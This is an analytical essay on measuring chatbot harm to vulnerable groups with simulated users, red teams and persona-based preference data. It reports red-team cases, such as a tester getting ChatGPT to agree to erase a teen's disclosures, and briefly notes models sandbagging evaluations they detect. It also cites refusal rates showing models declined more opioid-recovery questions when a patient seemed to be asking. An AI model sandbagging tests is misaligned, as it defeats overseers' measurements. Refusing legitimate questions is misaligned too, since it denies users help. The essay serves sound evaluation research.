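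The number of bad replies can fall a lot while the harm they do falls only a little. Suppose a chatbot sends 100 bad replies, of which 80 each lower the reader's wellbeing by 1 point and 20 each lower it by 20 points, for a total loss of 480 points. An update that removes 75 of the mild replies reduces the number of bad replies by 75% but reduces the harm by only about 16%. If the severe replies go mainly to one group, that group will hardly benefit from the update.

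In a similar test, experts rated a therapy chatbot's sessions with artificial users. The ratings identify what to improve before people try the chatbot, but Kuhlmeier (2026) rightly cautions that the test's design limits what anyone can conclude about real therapy.

### Rankings that change with age

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues set out to evaluate how AI affects people's learning, health, relationships and finances. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, drew 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes a behaviour and classes it as beneficial or harmful. An LLM judge scored these behaviours in 48,540 simulated conversations involving ten models. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

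The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They were weakest at supporting users' own learning. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful.

Despite the benchmark's name, these scores measure how models behave. The link to human outcomes comes from other research, because each metric must be justified by something such as a published study. For example, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite evidence that relying on AI without guidance can weaken learning, so they class guiding a student's reasoning towards an answer as beneficial. If a study's participants were university students, a metric based on it also applies their average result to a 13-year-old.

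The ranking of models also shifted with the age of the simulated users. Made-up figures show what that can and can't reveal:

| Simulated users | Model X avoids harmful behaviour | Model Y avoids harmful behaviour | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 60% | 65% | Y |
| Adults | 75% | 70% | X |

A school could reasonably use this result to choose Y, but the change in ranking doesn't show which age group gets worse replies. In the table, teenagers do. If both of their figures were 30 points higher, they would get the better replies, and the ranking would still change in the same way. Neither set of figures shows which age group the harmful replies hurt more.

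Some of the shift could also be noise. The 48,540 conversations are spread across 809 metrics and ten models, which works out to six per metric for each model. An average over hundreds of metrics can still be precise, but a result for one metric at one age is based on very few conversations.

### When clinicians already agree

A developer might reply that clinicians agree that some outputs are harmful, so nobody needs to estimate their effects. For example, a chatbot shouldn't give a suicidal person a suicide method.

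Many decisions don't require knowing the size of a harm. To block a reply, for example, a developer needs to know only that it does harm and has no benefit that could outweigh the harm. Clinicians can make that judgement. Transluce describes half of its 14 behaviours as clinically validated, with a well-understood effect on people in crisis. A chatbot that shows the harmful ones less often is safer in that respect, and simulated conversations are a good way to compare how often chatbots show them.

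Developers can use clinicians' consensus to rank some groups by harm. If clinicians agree that a reply is more dangerous to one group than to another, and the first group receives it at least as often, then the reply harms the first group more. For example, information about suicide methods is more dangerous to someone planning suicide than to someone who isn't. But if users with psychosis receive more replies that confirm false beliefs, and users with depression receive more that deepen hopelessness, a developer can't tell which group is harmed more just from clinicians' agreement that both kinds of reply are bad.

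Clinicians also agree less than the word "consensus" suggests. In the study that Bentley reports, clinicians had trained on the same rubric, yet in 63 of their 229 disagreements one chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". This was the most common disagreement and the starkest one available. Agreement was generally high, which shows that the clinicians applied the rubric in the same way, but not that the rubric predicts harm. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that best practice in this area is still changing and that their rubric may have to change too.

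Flattery and reassurance are much less clearly harmful than information about suicide methods. In the *Peer Review File*, a reviewer who works on digital therapies points out that validating a person's emotions and treating their experiences as normal are foundations of good therapy for psychosis. Some people with psychosis watch themselves so anxiously for signs of relapse that the anxiety makes a relapse more likely. Telling such a person that a bad night is normal could be good care, or it could lead them to overlook a real warning sign. The researchers agreed that validation and reassurance aren't harmful in themselves. They become a concern when, for example, they endorse distorted beliefs or discourage someone from seeking help.

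Reassurance is a particular problem in obsessive-compulsive disorder because it can relieve anxiety briefly while keeping the disorder going. Each reassuring reply looks kind, and the harm may take weeks of repetition to build up. A test that stops after ten exchanges could easily underestimate that harm, which may be one reason simulated users with the disorder had the lowest scores in SIM-VAIL.

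Research on people doesn't yet settle the question. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review in *npj Digital Medicine* that covered 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic and how this affects users. Cheng and colleagues measured effects of flattery on ordinary adults, but their experiments were too small to rule out sizeable differences between groups.

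Creative writing about suicide is even harder to judge. Transluce found that recent models will write it even when details suggest that the story is about the user, and it treats this as a grey area. Such a story might give one person some distance from their despair but help another rehearse a plan. A refusal might protect the second person, or it might end the only conversation in which they were being honest. More simulated conversations would show how often models agree to write the story, but not how the story or a refusal affects real users.

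Many replies now also combine help and harm. Axios reports that a reply may include advice to seek support alongside the material the user asked for, such as practical help in preparing for death. Clinicians can agree that the advice is good and the material is bad without knowing how the whole reply affects the user. The effect depends on which part the user acts on, which may differ between groups. A teenager with a parent in the next room might follow the advice to talk to someone, while an isolated adult might use only the material.

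## Red-teaming: finding a failure and ranking the people it hurts

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures in which testers try to make an AI system behave harmfully so that its developer can fix the problem. A scored evaluation runs the same conversations with every chatbot, but a red team drops unproductive approaches and pursues the ones that seem to work. The testers can be people or language models. An automated red team might write a message, read the reply and adjust its next attempt, thousands of times over.

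Much red-teaming concerns malicious users, who will try anything. When the concern is harm to a vulnerable user, the test conversations have to be ones that such a person might really have. For example, a frightened 14-year-old won't type a nonsensical string of characters that disables a chatbot's safeguards, though finding that string is a serious discovery if criminals could use it.

### Four claims a red team might make

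| Claim | What the simulated users have to get right |
|---|---|
| The failure exists | One conversation that a real member of the group could have |
| It occurs at a certain rate | The range of the group's conversations, in the right proportions |
| It occurs more often in one group than in another | The range and proportions for both groups, or errors that shift both rates equally |
| It doesn't occur in a group | Every kind of conversation that could trigger it, including rare ones |

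*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American watchdog group Common Sense Media, reports a test of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI gives to teenagers. On an account registered to a 13-year-old, a tester described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult. The tester was playing a part, but a real teenager could easily have typed the same thing, so one conversation is enough to show that ChatGPT can fail in this way.

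Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a reproduced failure shows the system is capable of the behaviour, which clean results can't rule out. (This is not the Kaur who led *Who's Asking?*.) The main risk is a false alarm, such as a judge misreading a harmless reply.

It is harder to estimate how often users encounter a failure than to find one. Commbox's *Fake friend* summarises a test in which researchers repeatedly sent ChatGPT prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, and classed 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. That is the failure rate on the researchers' own prompts. If one in a hundred teenagers' conversations resembled those prompts and the rest were harmless, the rate across all their conversations would be about 0.5%. PBS, reporting on the test, rightly noted that the stakes are high even if only a small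 subset of users talk to ChatGPT this way, but the number of people at risk depends on the size of that subset. An automated red team that adapts its messages is more likely to find a failure, but its success rate is an even worse guide to how often ordinary users receive harmful responses.

Comparing groups adds another problem, because the red team may not have searched equally hard for failures affecting each one. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations with suicidal users and 5% of conversations with users who have eating disorders. A red team that holds 50 conversations as suicidal users has a 92% chance of finding at least one failure. If it holds ten as users with eating disorders, the chance is 40%. Its report could list a failure for one group and none for the other, even though the chatbot fails both groups at the same rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova,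 Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates, the share of attempts that produce a failure, similarly use figures that aren't comparable. The paper discusses comparisons between AI systems and between methods of attack, but its argument applies equally to groups of users.

### When a clean result reassures too much

Testers need many conversations to claim that a failure doesn't occur in a group, even if their simulated users are perfect. Kaur calculates that they need 299 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs 1% of the time. For a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time, they need about 3,000. Each group needs that many trials of its own. The VERA-MH suicide-risk test holds 60 conversations with high-risk personas, and a system that passed all of them could still have a failure rate of about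 5%.

Kaur nevertheless argues against dismissing clean results. After 520 clean trials, the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. But the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. A developer can therefore establish with fairly few trials that a common failure is absent, but can hardly do the same for rare failures, which may include the ones that kill people.

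This arithmetic assumes that simulated users trigger the failure as often as real ones would. More generally, a test is more informative when its results differ more between safe and unsafe systems. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure elicits harmful behaviour from an unsafe system 90% of the time and from an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful attempt is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which the unsafe system would fail 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%. A few attempts by a skilled red team can therefore provide far more evidence than thousands of benchmark prompts.

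Poor simulated users can do the opposite and miss a real failure. If simulated teenagers never take back what they have said, they will never trigger the memory failure that the institute's tester found, and 10,000 conversations without that failure would be no better evidence of its absence than ten.

Short tests have the same weakness. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that chatbots often replied appropriately to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges but did dramatically worse in longer conversations. A chatbot might also detect that it is being tested. Kaur cites evidence that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, but a model that detected an oddly articulate "teenager" could equally become more careful than usual.

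Simulated users can also miss vulnerabilities that nobody thought to write into a persona. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that companies had concentrated on detecting suicidal thoughts and had improved significantly at it, but their chatbots consistently missed warning signs of other conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Those chatbots could have done well in a test that used personas written around suicide risk.

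When the users are real, random selection gives some protection against missing a vulnerable group. If 1% of people have a certain vulnerability, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, even if the researchers have never heard of the vulnerability. A set of 100 personas built from a list of traits will include it only if the list does. Life stories that a model writes freely might include it by chance, but the testers wouldn't know to look at those users separately.

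### Real customers and simulated ones

The best evidence on whether AI systems fail in the same places with simulated conversation partners as with real ones comes from customer service. The benchmark τ-bench has an AI agent handle requests such as exchanging a desk lamp, while a language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds at a task if it makes the right changes in the shop's database and gives the customer the right information.

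Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customer with people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, measured by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. Each participant tried four tasks. The researchers recruited about 40 people for each group in the table, but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated customer. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with the simulated customer.

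| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
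| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The last column averages the gap between simulated and real success at each level of difficulty. Across all American participants, this gap was 15.1 points, although their overall success rate, 45.2%, was only about five points below the simulated rate. The overall difference was smaller because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, so the errors partly cancelled. On tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans, and on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulation, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty precisely. A task with no successes in five runs might well have one in the next five.

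That problem can't explain the differences between groups, since the study compared everyone with the same simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English as a whole, almost exactly the simulated figure, but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who trusted the simulation would have overestimated the agent's success with the second group by more than ten points, and nothing in the simulated results would have suggested that this group existed. The gap between the dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It reached nearly 19 points among the oldest participants. Differences between countries were not significant.

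The Standard American English speakers were all white and the African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers were all Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. But the agent saw only text, and the researchers had removed names from the tasks, so the gap must have come from differences in what people wrote. For AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action but got the details wrong, such as exchanging the correct item for the wrong model.

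The simulation also overstated how often the agent was to blame. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of the human ones. Real customers misunderstood things or left things out, and were solely responsible for 62.2% of their failures. A red team relying on simulated customers would have found plenty of faults in how the agent handled clear requests, but too few in how it handled the confused requests a developer should expect from people in distress.

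Attempts to fix the simulated customer made it more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. It used polite expressions in 39.2% of its turns, twice as often as people did. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use fewer, its average error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indians but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a name and a home city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, increased it for Kenyans by 8.6 and left it about the same for Nigerians. A developer who had checked only the Indian results would have adopted a prompt that made the Kenyan simulation worse. The study shows that a generic simulated user can hide a gap between groups, but the researchers didn't test whether one instructed to write in African American Vernacular English would also hide it.

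A larger comparison, which did not break results down by group, suggests the problem is general. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. On a scale of resemblance to people from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. Simulated customers tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. The researchers call this an "easy mode" because agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

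The people in both studies were acting too, since the researchers had given them their tasks. Someone who really wants a refund may be more persistent or angrier.

### What simulated users say about themselves

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by starting with about 1,000 conversations that people had held with chatbots for their own purposes, on subjects from travel to mental health. They summarised what each person wanted, had seven simulators pursue the same goal with GPT-4o-mini, and compared the results on eight dimensions: length, style, language errors, the intentions users pursue, the feedback they give, the emotions they express, the knowledge they show and what they reveal about their own lives.

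Simulated users were easier to deal with on most of these measures. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the simulators built by prompting an assistant model wrote between 309 and 2,102. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 made language errors less than a third as often as real users did. Prompted simulators also expressed more joy, praised the chatbot more and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans.

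That last habit matters most for vulnerable users, because it gives the chatbot information that a real person might not share. In the PENGUIN benchmark, replies scored much better when the model had information about the user's circumstances. A simulated user who announces her eating disorder in the first message may therefore get a much safer reply than a real user who asks only for a diet plan.

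More specific personas made the oversharing worse. Liu and colleagues tested each prompted model both as "a human user" and with a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. They measured how far each model was from what real users revealed about themselves, with 0 as a perfect match. GPT-5.2's score rose from 58.0 to 91.5 with the specific persona, and the other two models' scores also rose. The model seems prone to mention any fact in its persona prompt. Red teams write especially detailed personas for vulnerable groups, so simulated members of those groups are likely to disclose too much.

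UserLM, the model that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, did much better, with a distance of 22.7. Its training data overlapped with the test conversations, which probably improved its score. UserLM also failed to reproduce how emotion varies by subject, such as real users expressing sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names. Liu and colleagues conclude that some subjects may need their own simulators. They didn't compare groups of users, so their results show why a simulated conversation may go too smoothly but not for which groups.

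### Roles instead of demographics

Stating a person's race or diagnosis in a persona prompt makes the model more likely to write a stereotype. Kaur and colleagues, who compared replies to patients, caregivers and practitioners, tried to avoid this by describing what people are doing rather than who they are. They used 10,017 posts from the opioid recovery forum to define each role by its goals, behaviour and experiences, then had the model imply the role when it rewrote the questions. For example, a question might mention the helplessness of watching a son in withdrawal instead of saying "I am a caregiver".

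GPT-4.1, which the researchers had checked against human raters, classified 93% of the simulated questions as human-like, compared with 96% of real chatbot queries and 100% of real forum posts. With simpler prompts, it classified only 27% to 67% of the simulated questions as human-like, and many of those prompts' questions stated the user's role outright.

This design works well for showing that a failure exists, and it partly solves the problem of unequal searching, because every question appears once in each role. Models refused 15% of the questions when a patient seemed to be asking, 9% for caregivers and 5% for practitioners. Since the questions were the same, the gap must come from how the role was written. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 38% of patients' questions.

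A believable question can still be unusual. Equal numbers of patients, caregivers and practitioners don't match any real population, and people who post in a recovery forum have already decided to seek help. Roles can also be stereotypes. The patient role calls for an informal tone and emotional self-disclosure, but some patients write formally and without emotion. The researchers acknowledge that one forum may not contain every role. Each of their tests is also a single question, so they would miss a failure that first appears in the tenth exchange.

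### Adults posing as teenagers

Some red teams use human testers instead of language models to simulate users. A tester who types as a 13-year-old is relying on an adult's idea of teenagers. *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, says that its researchers adopt teenage personas ranging from curious to vulnerable to provocative, drawing on expert advice and examples of real conversations between children.

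For *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched its teenage version on August 18, 2026, and half afterwards. To find out how bad a conversation has to get before ChatGPT alerts a parent, they played four teenagers, aged 13 to 17, with written histories of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders. They used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and spoke explicitly about the danger for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In the rest of the testing, two accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects produced four alerts, so the institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history.

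OpenAI objected to the simulation, telling the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. Writing for the institute, Fowler adds in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that alerts failed well beyond that window.

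So the failure probably exists, but its extent among real teenagers is unclear, because few of them create an account and go straight into a crisis. The institute argues that a teenager with months of homework questions behind them may be no better protected. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation, since the accounts in the alert test had no such history. (Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews.)

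A test of age detection has a similar gap. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI's system also considers how long an account has existed and how it is used, which an adult can't fake in a week. The result shows that saying "I'm 13" may not be enough, but it doesn't show what share of real 13-year-olds the system misses.

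The institute also detected no difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. For the mental health and friendship prompts, the testers used the same words or played similar parts for both ages, so the result suggests that the registered age has little effect. Real 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds could still get different replies, because they write differently and ask about different things.

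Among prompts that psychiatrists had marked in advance as needing a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline after the launch in 77% of replies about suicide and self-harm, 3% of those about depression and none of those about eating disorders. These figures are weak evidence for ranking the conditions, because the prompts differed between them and 83% of the replies about eating disorders did offer some kind of resource, such as a referral to a professional. Comparing replies from before and after the launch is more reliable because the prompts were the same. The share of replies about depression that named a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% after it, but the Youth AI Safety Institute notes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the meantime.

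Human testers use the actual app, which gives them one clear advantage over most simulated users. The institute's testers saw ChatGPT interrupt a long conversation about disordered eating to ask for an App Store rating, which a test of the model alone would have missed. Language models are cheaper and can repeat a conversation hundreds of times with small changes. Nobody has shown that adults are better than language models at writing like teenagers in crisis, and the institute didn't compare its testers' messages with those of real teenagers.

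### Asking the people concerned

Clinicians can correct some of these errors. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts needed a crisis resource. Their judgments also showed that ChatGPT offered a resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that didn't need one. A teenager who sees a referral after every question may stop reading them. But clinicians mostly meet people who have reached a clinic, and they hear only what those people are willing to tell a clinician.

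People who have lived through a condition know other things, such as how they hid it, what they typed late at night and which well-meant replies made matters worse. The Youth AI Safety Institute asks whether a product's makers followed the principle "nothing about us without us". The same question applies to red teams. A 15-year-old could tell a tester which sentences no 15-year-old would write, and might think of a danger that nobody has listed. Kaur and colleagues likewise argue that evaluations have to involve real users, to learn which responses people prefer and how preferences differ between users.

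People with experience of a condition can help without talking to the chatbot. They can suggest situations, correct personas or read selected transcripts, with pay, support and the freedom to stop. Asking someone who has recovered from an eating disorder to spend an afternoon extracting dangerous advice from a chatbot could hurt them and is hard to justify. Even the researchers who worked on the opioid questions scheduled breaks and debriefings for themselves.

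Advice from people who have had psychosis helps a red team find failures more than it helps measure how common they are. Five such people can show that a persona is wrong or that a kind of conversation is missing, and the red team can then look for the failure. But they can't say how common that conversation is, and people well enough to volunteer may differ from those at greatest risk.

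## Simulated people in preference data meant to represent many groups

Developers also use simulated people to decide how a chatbot should behave. They collect preference data, in which people rate or compare candidate replies, and train the model to write replies like the ones raters preferred. If most raters come from one group, the model mostly learns that group's preferences. Simulated raters could cheaply fill in for the missing groups, but only if they disagree where real groups do.

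### How 80 raters overrule 20

Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. A hundred raters compare a reply that suggests finding comfort in faith with a secular one. Eighty accept the religious reply, and 20 object to it and choose the other. The usual method gives each reply a score r so that

P(religious reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

matches the raters' choices. If 80% choose the religious reply, the gap r₁ − r₂ is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Training then pushes the model towards higher-scoring replies, while a setting called β limits how far it moves from its starting point. If the model was equally likely to write either reply at first, training that fully succeeds gives

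odds of the religious reply = e^(1.39/β) = 4^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as among the raters, but with β = 0.1, a common setting, they are about a million to 1. At that setting, the 20 objectors have almost no influence on what any user reads. The data also don't show how strongly they objected, because mild irritation and deep hurt each count as one choice.

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that serve people whose preferences conflict. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) list several approaches in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. A personalised model would write the secular reply for users who want it. A distributional approach would preserve the 80–20 split instead of discarding the smaller side. Methods from social choice theory, the study of voting rules, would replace simple majority with another rule, such as choosing the reply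 that leaves the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. To personalise by group or protect a group, a developer has to know which raters objected.

### Datasets that record who gave each rating

*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes an early dataset that keeps this information. It has more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, each judged by many people. In one conversation, discussed in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap is 34 percentage points, but with so few raters its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 61. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it isn't typical.

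*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM (2024), in which 1,500 people in 75 countries talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose and gave 68,371 ratings. Participants also described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. But each person wrote their own prompts, so PRISM can't show how two groups would rate the same reply.

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset partly solves this problem. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Ten raters are enough to reveal disagreement, but a group that makes up a fifth of all raters would contribute only about two of the ten.

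Zhang and colleagues also found that the set of replies offered to raters can hide their disagreement. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and tested 21 models on the same everyday prompts. The models' English replies leaned so consistently towards secular and individualistic values that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies independently, traditional values appeared in only 15% of the sets on average. Asking for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. If all four replies are secular, neither a religious rater nor a simulated religious rater can express a preference for a religious one.

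### How much demographics explain

Demographics seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement between individual raters, though the amount varies by task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that the DICES raters agreed little (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but that their ratings were only weakly linked to their demographics. The link was stronger for ratings of toxic comments, where age mattered most.

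In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to predict how individual people rated texts. They used five datasets, including part of DICES, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in total. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary number that identified the rater.

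When the training data included other ratings by the same people, demographics improved the predictions, but each person's identifying number improved them much more. For people who weren't in the training data, demographics barely helped. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the gain from demographics mainly to raters with a unique combination of traits, which identified them as individuals.

Groups can still rate differently even when demographics barely help predict individual ratings. Suppose 75 of the 100 raters in the example are religious and 9 of them object, while 11 of the 25 non-religious raters object. Non-religious raters are almost four times as likely to object (44% versus 12%). Yet the best guess for any individual in either group is still "accept", so knowing a rater's group wouldn't make the guesses more accurate. The difference between groups can still matter to a developer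 choosing a reply for millions of people.

Some disagreement comes from people's own inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored an identical reply to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The search looked only for gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. Kirk and colleagues give a better idea of how often people are inconsistent. They had 530 returning PRISM participants each compare four models. Participants' top-rated model was also their top-ranked model only 68.8% of the time, even within the same session.

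Kirk and colleagues also found that personalisation helped less than one might expect. They trained a pooled model on everyone's PRISM ratings and a personalised model that also learned each person's own preferences. Participants rated the personalised model only 1.46 points higher out of 100. This may be because people share many preferences, or because the pooled model already suited participants who returned to the same subjects.

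### Preferences from synthetic people

A developer can have a language model, instead of human raters, judge replies under a series of persona prompts. Castricato and colleagues did this in PERSONA (2024), a dataset of preferences from synthetic people with profiles based on American census data. Kirk and colleagues cite this work as an example of the standard way to give a model a persona.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built preference data from real people's survey answers. They selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries from the Integrated Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as family, work and the qualities children should learn. They gave a language model a respondent's demographics and some of their answers. The model then wrote a situation in which those values would matter, a reply the person should prefer and one they should not. A second prompt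 expanded the replies to a natural length. The whole process produced about 500,000 preferences.

The survey answers are real, but nobody asked the respondents about the replies. Someone who told an interviewer that obedience is important in children might still dislike a chatbot that recommends strictness.

Agarwal and colleagues checked that the synthetic data kept the differences between countries. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% by guessing. Stereotypes would also make countries easy to tell apart, so the researchers also compared the spread of respondents within each country and found it similar. Training a model on the data moved its values closer to those that a separate study of managers had measured in the target countries,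 with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives.

In another test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two models' replies was more typical of their country's values, and they more often chose those from the models trained on PLURAL. This supports the claim that the data carry information about national averages, but it doesn't show that the people would prefer those replies themselves, or that the data capture differences between groups within a country.

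### Persona prompts compared with real raters

To represent a group, a persona prompt should at least move a model's ratings closer to that group's ratings. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that persona prompts rarely did this for politeness and offensiveness, according to *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026). Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White raters.

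Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran a larger test in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, using 23 models that anyone can download. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails, with and without a prompt to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. On average, the prompt barely changed how closely models trained as assistants matched that group's ratings. But the match improved for White raters and men, and worsened for Black raters, Asian raters and women.

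The ratings of offensiveness show why. The table converts them to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Real raters, compared with everyone's average | Change caused by the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |

Black raters found the comments 7 points more offensive than White raters did, and the persona prompts produced a gap of 10.6 points. Men rated the comments 0.3 points more offensive than women did, but with the persona prompts, simulated women's ratings were 4.3 points higher than simulated men's. Asian raters gave lower politeness scores than average, while the Asian persona raised the models' scores. Only 251 people rated the comments for offensiveness, so the smaller groups' averages are uncertain, but the models clearly exaggerated the difference between women and men.

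A persona prompt made base models, which have not been trained as assistants, more accurate for every group. That points to assistant training as a possible source of the problem. Base models were still less accurate than the assistants, because they started 0.077 behind on a scale from 0 to 1 and gained an average of 0.014.

More detailed personas didn't reliably help. For Black women, a prompt naming both race and gender moved the assistants' offensiveness ratings even further from the real ones than a prompt naming only one. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried every combination of up to nine traits on five small models. When traits helped at all, agreement with people usually peaked at one to three traits and was lower with the full list. Part of that peak may be luck, because eight traits can form 28 pairs but only one full list, and the best of 28 results will tend to look good.

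### Better than a few raters

The most favourable evidence comes from asking models to estimate a group's overall rating instead of playing its members. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 people from each group had rated each comment. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

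The reason is that a few raters are a very noisy sample. If V is the variance of ratings within a group, the average of k randomly chosen members has an expected squared error of V/k. A model does better when

bias² + variance of the model's estimates < V/k

In a group where 20% object, V is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An estimate of that share from four raters then has a typical error of √(0.16/4), or 20 percentage points. A model as accurate as four raters is useful to a developer who can't afford more raters, but it could easily estimate 40% when the true share is 20%.

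Amin and colleagues also tested predictions of how groups differed on each comment. For women and men, the best model's predicted differences had a correlation of 0.34 with the real ones, compared with 0.27 for people judging their own group, but this gap was not statistically significant. For men and non-binary people, the human correlation was 0.31, while several models scored between 0.05 and 0.08. Only GPT-5.1, set to low or moderate reasoning, did about as well as people.

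Longer reasoning could make the estimates worse. For a comment declaring that men are trash, Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would call it toxic, but 89% did. The model had reasoned that they were not the target, so its estimate reflected whether they ought to be offended instead of how they would actually react.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, compared 45 models with people on 20 datasets. They asked for the whole distribution of answers and scored it as

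S = 100 × (1 − distance from the human answers / distance of a uniform guess from the human answers)

so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. On DICES it scored 78, one of the best results for any dataset, but that was for all the raters together.

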